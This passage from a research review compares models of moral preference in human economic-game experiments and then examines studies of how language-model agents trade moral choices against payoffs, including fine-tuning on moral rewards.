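Subjects chose a move for every situation in both roles, and were equally likely to be assigned either role. They also estimated how likely other people were to make each move, and could earn money for accuracy.

Two of the trust games show why roles and beliefs matter. In both games, each player gets 30 points if the first mover doesn't invest. If the first mover invests and the second mover keeps the proceeds, the first mover gets 10 points and the second gets 90. If the second mover shares, each player gets 50 points in one game and 70 in the other.

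If a subject expects second movers to keep the proceeds and cares only about outcomes, the payoff from sharing can't affect her decision to invest. A moral concern makes that payoff relevant if she would share as second mover, because both players would get it if everyone acted as she does. By the model's formula, and with no aversion to being behind, she then invests in the 50-point game if κ is at least 1/3 and in the 70-point game if κ is at least 1/5. With a κ of 0.25, she would invest only in the 70-point game, even though she expects the same behaviour from others in both.

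Van Leeuwen and Alger's main utility function combines this concern with the two Fehr–Schmidt weights. All the amounts in it are expected values, given the subject's stated beliefs:

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead + κ × own payoff if both players used the subject's strategy

They estimated the weights that best fitted the subjects' choices, allowing for random error. They left 24 people out of the main analysis because each had at least one implausibly large estimated weight. The table shows the results for the other 112, treated as one, two or three types.

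| Number of types | Type | Share of subjects | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Everyone | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two | Averse to both kinds of inequality | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Two | Averse to being behind | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three | Averse to both kinds of inequality | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Three | Averse to being ahead | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Three | Averse to being behind | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

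No purely selfish type appears, and every type puts only a small weight on moral concern (κ is about 0.1). In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, a player with this utility function cooperates with a cooperator if 3β + 2κ is at least 1, where β is the weight on the dislike of being ahead. In the two-type model, this sum is 1.25 for the larger group and 0.2 for the smaller one. Without moral concern, the larger group's sum would still be 1.05, so its cooperation comes almost entirely from its dislike of being ahead. Neither group would cooperate with a defector. By this calculation, about six in ten subjects would give up 1 point to a cooperator and nothing to a defector, much like the simulated agent whose reward is its own payoff minus a penalty for betrayal.

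The split between the motives depends on subjects' attitudes to risk, and the estimates in the table assume that they are indifferent to it. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed a common form of risk aversion instead, the model fitted better, κ for the one-type model rose to 0.20 and β fell to about zero. The ultimatum game helps explain why. Proposing an equal split is safe because the other player can't reject it, so a cautious person may propose one even if they don't mind being ahead. In a model built only on inequality aversion, that caution could look like fairness.

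The evidence for the moral concern is also weaker for individuals than for groups. After a penalty for extra weights, the best model included κ for only 21 of the 112 subjects and was pure self-interest for another 21. Van Leeuwen and Alger predicted each person's choices in one game from their choices in the other 17. The self-interest model predicted 48.8 per cent correctly, the model with two inequality weights 55.2 per cent, and the model that added κ to those weights 55.5 per cent. A model without κ, in which the inequality weights changed with how the other player had behaved, predicted 59.1 per cent correctly. Adding κ did noticeably improve predictions in some models that assumed risk aversion.

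### Cooperating with a defector

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Zurich play a single game. Mutual cooperation gave each player 30 points and mutual defection 10. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 5. As in Tilburg, students chose for both roles and stated what they expected second movers to do.

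After the first mover had cooperated, 47 per cent of second movers cooperated, which lost them 20 points and gave the first mover 25. After a defection, only 16 per cent cooperated, although doing so lost them just 5 points and gave the first mover 40. In the Tilburg dilemmas, 31 per cent cooperated after cooperation and 6 per cent after defection.

Of the 96 students, 36 cooperated only with a cooperator, and altruism can't explain this pattern. Anyone willing to give up 20 points so that someone else gains 25 should also be willing to give up 5 so that they gain 40. The utilitarian agent from the simulations would also have more reason to cooperate after a defection, because cooperating then raises the joint payoff by 35 points, compared with 5 after cooperation.

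A Fehr–Schmidt player can behave as those 36 did if β is at least 4/9. But such a player never cooperates with a defector, just as in the simultaneous game, so inequality aversion alone can't explain the 15 students who did.

Miettinen and colleagues compared six models, first by counting the students whose three choices all fitted each model, given what each student believed about others. Students who made the same three choices had to have the same weights. Pure self-interest fitted 28 per cent of the students.

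Not all of the other 72 per cent were making moral sacrifices. Of the 45 students who always defected as second mover, 18 made a first move that went against self-interest, because the other move would have earned them more by their own beliefs. Eight of these 18 cooperated and ten defected. A strong fear of falling behind could explain why the ten gave up money by defecting.

A model can also fit many people because it allows almost any behaviour. Miettinen and colleagues therefore used a second score, which subtracts the share of possible observations that a model allows from the share of students it fits. A useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They also calculated the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower, and therefore better, when a model makes the observed choices more likely and uses fewer weights. For both measures, they assigned the same weights to students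 who made the same second-mover choices.

| Model | Students it fits | Fit minus flexibility | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

In the conditional welfare model, a person cares about the other player's payoff, but less when behind than when ahead. In the reciprocity model, a person may also stop caring about someone who has defected, or even want to harm them.

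*Homo moralis* has the best score after the correction for flexibility, but conditional welfare has the best BIC. When the models used the same weights for all 96 students, inequality aversion had the best BIC and the estimated κ was zero.

The good fit of *Homo moralis* is also hard to reconcile with the Tilburg results. Explaining the students who cooperated only with cooperators requires a κ of at least 0.8, eight times the typical Tilburg estimate. This is probably because κ alone has to explain their cooperation here, while in Tilburg the inequality weights also explained some of it.

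Conditional welfare and inequality aversion are more alike than they look in the table, because they differ only in their limits on the weights. Without those limits, the shared formula would fit 95 per cent of the students. The Fehr–Schmidt version excludes people who still care about someone who is ahead of them, and a few people in this experiment evidently did.

### Changing what counts as right

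All six models assign a fixed value to each outcome or strategy, whatever label the experimenter gives it. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested whether labels affect people's choices. In their Trade-Off Game, one player chooses between two ways of paying three people. The equal option gives everyone 13 cents. The efficient option gives the chooser 15 cents and the other two 23 and 13 cents. Some players read that the equal option was the "nice" one, and others read that the efficient option was.

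Among 498 American online workers, 47 per cent chose the equal option when it was called nice, and 6 per cent chose it when the efficient option was called nice. The same people also played a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the equal option was called nice, those who chose it cooperated more than those who didn't (49 per cent against 23 per cent). When the efficient option was called nice, those who chose the equal option cooperated less than those who didn't (15 per cent against 36 per cent).

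Only about 14 people chose the equal option against its label, so the reversal in this study is uncertain, but later studies make it more convincing. In one with 379 people, Capraro and Rand replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a dictator game. When the equal option was called nice, people who chose it gave away 40 per cent of their money, and those who chose the efficient option gave away 19 per cent. When the efficient option was called nice instead, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. The pattern also held when the labels were "fair" and "generous", and when players learned that most people before them had chosen the other option.

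This result is a problem for models built only on inequality aversion. In the three-player version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which averages the gaps with the other two players, the equal option is worth 13 and the efficient one 15 − 4α − β, so a player should choose equality whenever 4α + β is above 2, however the options are labelled. If dislike of inequality also drove cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, relabelling the options couldn't reverse the link between the two games. Capraro and Rand conclude that many people have a general preference for doing what they think is right, and that the situation helps determine what they think is right. *Homo moralis* doesn't explain the result either, because it applies to games in which both players are in the same position.

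The labels may have told people what the experimenter wanted to see. Capraro and Rand created this pressure deliberately, and in a separate survey large majorities judged whichever option was called nice to be the morally right one. But people who followed the labels may have been complying with the experimenter rather than acting morally. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, cite a study in which the labels had the same effect on public and private choices. This makes it less likely that people followed the labels to look good, but it doesn't rule out simple compliance.

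A player who follows the label on the equal option gives up 2 cents, while one who follows it on the efficient option gains 2 cents, so only the first choice shows a willingness to pay for acting morally.

### Bargaining with and without punishment

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara studied personal norms (people's own standards of right and wrong) in two bargaining games over 10 cents or 10 pence. In both, a proposer offers part of the money and a responder sets the lowest offer they will accept. If the offer is below that minimum, neither player gets anything in the ultimatum game, while in the impunity game the proposer still keeps their share and never learns of the refusal.

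In a study of 1,542 people, the average offer was 4.8 in the ultimatum game and 3.8 in the impunity game. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about moral concerns offered more in the impunity game, but not in the ultimatum game.

A second study tested cause and effect with 1,030 people. Half of them read the instruction "please decide according to what you think is morally right". The table shows the effect of this instruction.

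| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: average offer | 4.79 | 4.95 |
| Impunity game: average offer | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.04 | 3.97 |
| Impunity game: lowest acceptable offer | 3.39 | 4.23 |

Only the changes in the impunity game were statistically significant. Cost may explain this for proposers. A proposer who expects an ultimatum responder to reject a low offer already has a selfish reason to offer half, so the moral offer costs little or nothing and an appeal to morality can change little. In the impunity game, generosity always costs the proposer money, and the instruction raised the amount proposers gave up by 0.6 pence on average.

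The responders' behaviour is harder for inequality aversion to explain. Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to a Fehr–Schmidt responder. In the ultimatum game, refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder refuses if α is above 1/3. In the impunity game, refusing leaves the responder 8 behind instead of 6 and is worth −8α, so accepting is better for any α. Yet in the first study, 32 per cent of impunity responders demanded half, which means they were prepared to lose money and increase the inequality without punishing the proposer.

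The sums were tiny, and a responder loses money only if the offer falls below their demand. Since 61 per cent of impunity proposers in that study offered exactly half, many responders could demand up to half without losing anything. The questionnaire results also fit the second study less well for responders than for proposers, because higher moral scores went with higher demands about as strongly in both games.

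### What cooperation cost

The sequential dilemmas show most clearly how much money people give up to cooperate. In three of the Tilburg games, an exploiter got 90 points and the exploited player 10, while the payoff from mutual cooperation varied. Cooperating with a cooperator cost the second mover 35, 25 or 15 points (about €6, €4.25 and €2.55), and 20, 31 and 40 per cent did so, respectively. More people cooperated when it cost them less, although the partner also gained more in those games.

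The same data can show what each strategy would earn. In the Zurich experiment, 56 per cent of first movers cooperated, so a second mover who always defected would earn an average of 32.5 points against a randomly chosen first mover. One who cooperated only with cooperators would earn 21.3, and one who always cooperated would earn 19.1. Refusing to exploit cooperators therefore loses about 11 points, and also cooperating with defectors loses only about 2 more.

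Given how second movers behaved, first movers earned slightly more on average by cooperating (16.7 points) than by defecting (16.3). As in some of the simulations, cooperating made up for its material disadvantage by making the other player more likely to cooperate. In the Tilburg dilemma where mutual cooperation earned 75 points and mutual defection 30, first movers earned 47.5 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting. Even so, only 43 per cent of subjects cooperated first.

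People may therefore expect to gain from an act that looks generous. The Zurich students who cooperated only with cooperators thought, on average, that 67 per cent of second movers would cooperate if the first mover did, and that 12 per cent would cooperate after a defection. Given those beliefs, they could expect 21.8 points from cooperating first and 14.8 from defecting first. Nearly all of them cooperated first, which a researcher who hadn't asked about their beliefs could have mistaken for a sacrifice.

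These costs come from encounters with a random mix of people, not with opponents known to be selfish or inequality-averse. A second mover who refuses to exploit a cooperator always bears the full cost, because the first mover has already chosen. The subjects also played each game only once, with an anonymous partner, so their restraint couldn't affect how that partner treated them later. With a learning opponent, restraint can earn later cooperation or invite later exploitation.

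The experiments also don't provide a second score like the one in the simulations. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimate κ from the same choices that determine what a subject earns. It indicates how much payoff a person would give up to act on a principle, but it isn't independent evidence that someone who gave up money met their own moral standard.

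## Measuring the trade-off in language-model agents

A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can have it play a game by describing the game in writing and treating the model's answer as its move. They have measured the trade-off between moral reward and material payoff in such players in two ways.

One way to measure the trade-off is to give an existing model a choice in which acting morally lowers its payoff. This shows how models already in use behave, but the researcher has to guess what standard, if any, a model is applying. The other way is to train a model on a moral reward first. The researcher then knows the standard, and can train a second model the same way on the material payoff to serve as the selfish agent for comparison.

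The models in the experiments below all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

### Existing models in moral dilemmas

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in two repeated games, each with a neutral version and three moral ones. In the privacy version, two AI companies decide every month whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. In the green version, two makers of a supposedly safe household cleaner decide whether to use a cheaper formula that harms the environment. In the contract version, two business partners have signed an agreement to report and pool their earnings, and each decides whether to report truthfully.

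The first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a month with 88 customers, two honest companies get 44 each. A company that cheats alone gets 66 and leaves 22 for the other. If both cheat, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 and each gets 30. An honest company therefore gets 22 fewer customers than it would by cheating if its competitor is honest, and 8 fewer if its competitor cheats.

The second is a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of a budget to put into a shared pool. Normally the pool grows before the players divide it, so contributions benefit the group, but in the moral versions it stays the same size. If a player contributes 10, each player gets 5 back, which leaves the joint payoff unchanged. A utilitarian agent that counted only the two players' payoffs would therefore have no reason to contribute. The moral reason to contribute comes from the story, which includes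 a contract to keep or an outsider to protect.

Each model faced one opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected. In half of the runs, the model went bankrupt if its payoff in any month fell below 20. The prompts set no explicit goal, and after every round the model learned what its opponent had done. Backmann and colleagues ran each of the 32 combinations of game, framing, opponent and bankruptcy rule five times per model.

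The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated, or the share of its budget it contributed. The relative payoff puts each round's payoff on a scale from the lowest to the highest the model could have got against the same opponent move. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are averages calculated from the published results for the moral versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

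| Model | Morality, neutral versions | Morality, moral versions | Relative payoff, moral versions | Cooperation with a cooperator | Cooperation with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 24.4 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 | 57 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 | 61 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 49.3 | 21 | 27 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 28 | 5 |
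| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 17.8 | 30.1 | 68.6 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 76.1 | 9 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 83.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 91.5 | 1 | 1 |

Every model acted more morally when the story included a moral reason to, but none did so consistently. The models varied widely, from 8 to 76 per cent.

The payoff column adds almost no information beyond the morality score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model has only two possible payoffs against any given move, so it scores 0 when it cooperates and 100 when it defects. In the public goods game, the payoff score falls by one point for every point that the morality score rises. The two scores must therefore add up to about 100, and their sums in the table range from 98 to 101. Backmann and colleagues describe lower payoffs as a result of moral behaviour, but these measures allowed no other outcome.

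The relative payoff also doesn't show how much an agent loses by making a moral choice. GPT-4o-mini cooperated almost as often with defectors as with cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 88 customers a month, it would lose about 13 a month by cooperating with a cooperator but only about 4 by cooperating with a defector.

### Whether moral choices fell against defectors

On average across both games and all the moral versions, every model acted less morally against the defector. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 79 to 32 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini the smallest, from 79 to 74. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, four models cooperated slightly more with the defector.

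The results behind the averages differ by story. In the contract version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no model cooperated more with the defector than with the cooperator, and GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from 80 per cent with the cooperator to 9 per cent with the defector. In the privacy and green versions, six of the nine models cooperated more with the defector, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 45 per cent with the cooperator to 61 per cent with the defector.

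This makes moral sense, because a partner who breaks a contract arguably releases the other side from it, but a competitor's pollution doesn't make it more acceptable to pollute. Agents also have a selfish reason to cooperate more with defectors, since they give up less payoff by doing so. But the payoffs are the same in the contract version, where agents cooperated less with defectors, so payoffs alone can't explain the pattern.

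Five runs per combination is a small number, especially because some models either always or never cooperated within a run. In the privacy version without the bankruptcy rule, GPT-4o cooperated with the cooperator 40 per cent of the time. The spread between runs implies that it always cooperated in two of them and never in the other three.

The bankruptcy rule lowered every model's morality score, sometimes even where there was no risk of bankruptcy. As long as the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that cooperates with a cooperator gets more than 30 customers, well above the limit of 20. Yet with the rule in place, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation with the cooperator fell from 100 to 2 per cent in the privacy version and from 95 to 17 per cent in the green one. The model may have defected as a precaution against its opponent defecting, although this opponent never did.

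Backmann and colleagues also had some of the models play each other in the green version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o remained fairly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 rarely cooperated with anyone. These pairings could have shown whether a moral model gets its partner to cooperate, but the published comparison covers how morally each model acted, not how many points it earned.

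### Training a model on a moral reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the method of the earlier Q-learning studies to a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower task. They chose the smallest version, with about 2 billion adjustable numbers, because many agents will have to run on ordinary devices.

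The model received both players' previous moves and the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions labelled "action1" and "action2". The payoffs were those of the 2024 population study: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. After every few rounds, the algorithm raised the probability of the answers that had earned more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

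Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the joint payoff (utilitarian), a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated (deontological), and the model's own payoff combined with that penalty. The main opponents were tit-for-tat and a second copy of the model learning at the same time. The researchers also trained models against Always Cooperate, Always Defect and a random opponent.

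Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and so did the deontological one, although its norm allowed it to defect against defectors. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time but avoided betraying cooperators.

An exact copy of tit-for-tat would produce that last result. Each training episode begins with randomly chosen previous moves. If two tit-for-tat players start from mutual cooperation, they keep cooperating. If they start from mutual defection, they keep defecting, and from a mixed start they take turns exploiting each other. Averaged over the four starts, each player cooperates half the time. An earlier calculation showed why payoff plus a large enough penalty favours this kind of conditional cooperation.

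The material payoffs follow from the payoff table. Against tit-for-tat, over a five-round episode with a random start, a model that always defects averages 1.3 points a round, one that copies its opponent averages 2.0, and one that always cooperates averages 2.7. The fully cooperative models therefore each earned 1.4 points a round more than the selfish one.

As in the 2023 study, the gain depends on a selfish agent that learned a poor strategy. Tennant and colleagues call permanent defection a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy, but a far-sighted selfish player would cooperate with tit-for-tat. The fine-tuning may have rewarded each answer only for the points earned in that round, so tit-for-tat's later retaliation would not have counted against defecting.

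When two models learned together, the utilitarian model and the one with the combined reward defected slightly more than they did against tit-for-tat. In another test, Tennant and colleagues trained a model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, though less so than models trained on the moral reward throughout.

### What the trained models did in other games

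Tennant and colleagues then tested the models, with new action labels, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games against an opponent that moved at random. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. In the Defective Coordination game, each player gets 4 if both choose the action that takes defection's place in the payoff table, 1 if both choose the other action, and nothing if their choices differ.

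The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. The next table shows what that earns on average against a random opponent, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Own payoff if it always cooperates | Own payoff if it always defects | Joint payoff if it always cooperates | Joint payoff if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
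| Chicken | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the utilitarian model gives up payoff to raise the total, as its standard requires. In the Defective Coordination game, it gives up 1.5 points a round and lowers the total by 3, a loss its standard doesn't require. The model had learned to cooperate in a game where cooperation always raised the total, and it kept cooperating in this game, where cooperation doesn't always do so.

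The deontological model followed its norm in all five games, almost never defecting after its opponent had cooperated. When the opponent had defected, the model mostly defected too, although in training it had learned to generally cooperate. The norm permits either response to a defection, so the choice changes the model's payoff but not its moral score. Against a random opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperating earns 1 point a round less than always defecting, while copying the opponent's last move earns 0.5 less.

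*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalised a moral framework. Some of Tennant and colleagues' tests support the objection. When they kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the moral models appeared worse and the selfish model appeared very moral, because it had learned to choose "action2", which now meant cooperation. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with new labels, apparently because the models had learned to favour a position in the table. Most models played much the same when the researchers reversed only the rows or only the columns.

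The prompt also makes the results hard to interpret. It asked every model, including those trained with a moral reward, which action it would take "to achieve the highest possible score in points", so a moral model that cooperated with a defector was giving the wrong answer. Training may have given the model a value that overrides the instruction, or may only have taught it a set answer to a familiar prompt. When a prompt described a similar dilemma without payoffs, such as whether to clean a shared house or wait for a flatmate to do it, the models' choices moved closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cooperation.

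### Training on *Homo moralis* examples

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, uses worked examples instead of rewards. GPT-4o first responded to the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to people in Tilburg. It chose moves in both roles and predicted what others would do, but didn't play against anyone.

Before any training, GPT-4o cooperated first in 97 per cent of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and returned cooperation in 98 per cent, compared with 30 and 31 per cent for people. Its answers hardly changed with the payoffs, and it cooperated at high rates whether the prompt told it to be self-interested or moral. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these dilemmas.

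Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy to be selfish and another to be a *Homo moralis* player. They set κ, the weight this player puts on what would happen if everyone acted alike, to 0.5. Each copy learned from 400 sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with random payoffs. A program calculated the best strategy for the intended type, assuming that other players cooperated as often as the people in Tilburg did, and wrote out the reasoning step by step. In most of the examples, altruism, inequality aversion or the type intended for the other copy would have led to a different strategy.

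In the sequential dilemmas, the selfish copy never cooperated as second mover. The moral copy returned cooperation in 89 per cent of cases and cooperated with defectors in 6 per cent. It gave up between 5 and 45 points by returning cooperation, depending on the game, and almost nothing in its responses to defectors.

In one game, the moral copy returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, and the formula explains why. Mutual cooperation paid 45 each, while exploitation paid 90 and 10, an average of 50. Players who are equally likely to be in either role would do better if everyone cooperated first and defected second. (The paper's text gives the payoff for mutual cooperation as 55, but its results table gives 45, and only 45 fits this explanation.)

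In the game where mutual cooperation did pay 55, the moral copy always returned cooperation, although its own utility formula favoured exploiting first movers who cooperated. Returning cooperation adds 2.5 to the moral part of its utility. But the copy predicted that 90 per cent of first movers would cooperate, so not exploiting them takes 7.9 from the selfish part. Either the copy acted more morally than Lu and colleagues had trained it to, or it had learned a simpler rule.

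There were other failures:

- The selfish copy always cooperated as first mover, even when defecting would have earned it more by its own stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suggest that too many training examples favoured cooperating first.
- In the trust games, it shared the proceeds 55 per cent of the time, although keeping them would have earned it 10 to 40 points more.
- In one ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points and took 10 instead.
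- The moral copy always proposed an equal split in the ultimatum games and accepted only about half of unequal offers. The theory says a *Homo moralis* player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer.

Lu and colleagues estimated the moral copy's preferences from its answers and found a κ of 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. But the weight on being ahead, which should have been zero, was 0.44. That weight was 0.61 in GPT-4o before this training, so some of the cooperation may have come from the original model.

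The copies also set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Under prompts that encouraged competition, the selfish copy charged the competitive price and the moral copy charged less. The formula implies the opposite, because a seller who considers what it would earn if both sellers charged its price has a reason to charge more, since both would profit. The moral copy may have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour that includes the customers, although the training examples contained no customers.

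### Wording, labels and familiar answers

The same version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, behaved in opposite ways in two of these studies. Lu and colleagues found that it returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time. In the neutral Prisoner's Dilemma of Backmann and colleagues, it never cooperated with an opponent who always cooperated, except under the bankruptcy rule, when it did so 17 per cent of the time. The first study asked about a single sequential game and limited answers to 20 characters. The second used a repeated game with simultaneous moves and asked the model to think step by step. Any of these differences could be responsible, so neither figure measures a fixed disposition of the model.

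Smaller changes to the instructions also affect cooperation. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated with defectors in only 2 per cent of cases under their own instructions, but continued to cooperate after a defection when given the exact instructions that the people in Tilburg had received. They describe the overall pattern as robust, but whether an agent is exploitable depends on whether it cooperates with defectors.

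To check the effect of rewording, Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases each of two prompts, then tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Morality scores changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. However, in three of the four cases the original score was already 100 or close to 0, which left little room for change in one direction. The paraphrases also kept the moral story and the order of the options.

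*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary from one sample to the next, and that superficial changes to a prompt add more instability. It proposes measures of whether an agent follows a coherent policy despite this noise. To measure how much payoff an agent loses by acting morally, researchers therefore need to ask each question many times, swap the labels and the order of the actions, and compare a prompt to maximize points with one that sets no goal. If an agent's apparent morality changes with the labels, its moral conduct is too unstable for them to measure that loss.

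A researcher also has to change the payoffs until the moral action changes. A model that has learned "cooperate" acts the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma as one that has learned "maximise the joint payoff", and only a game like Defective Coordination, where the two rules call for different actions, can distinguish them. Another reason to vary the game is that the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks. Tennant and colleagues avoided its name and the words "cooperate" and "defect" so that the model couldn't recall an answer.

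### An opponent that dislikes inequality

None of these studies pairs a moral language model with an inequality-averse opponent. An experimenter couldn't rely on GPT-4o to stay inequality-averse in that role. Its answers to Lu and colleagues fit a strong dislike of being ahead, but it exploited cooperators in the neutral games of Backmann and colleagues.

A programmed opponent would be more dependable, and tit-for-tat can stand in for a short-sighted Fehr–Schmidt player whose dislike of being ahead, β, is strong enough. With the payoffs Tennant and colleagues used for their language model, β must be above 1/4. The training runs against tit-for-tat are therefore the closest evidence so far on play against such a player. In those runs, the fully cooperative models earned more than the selfish one.
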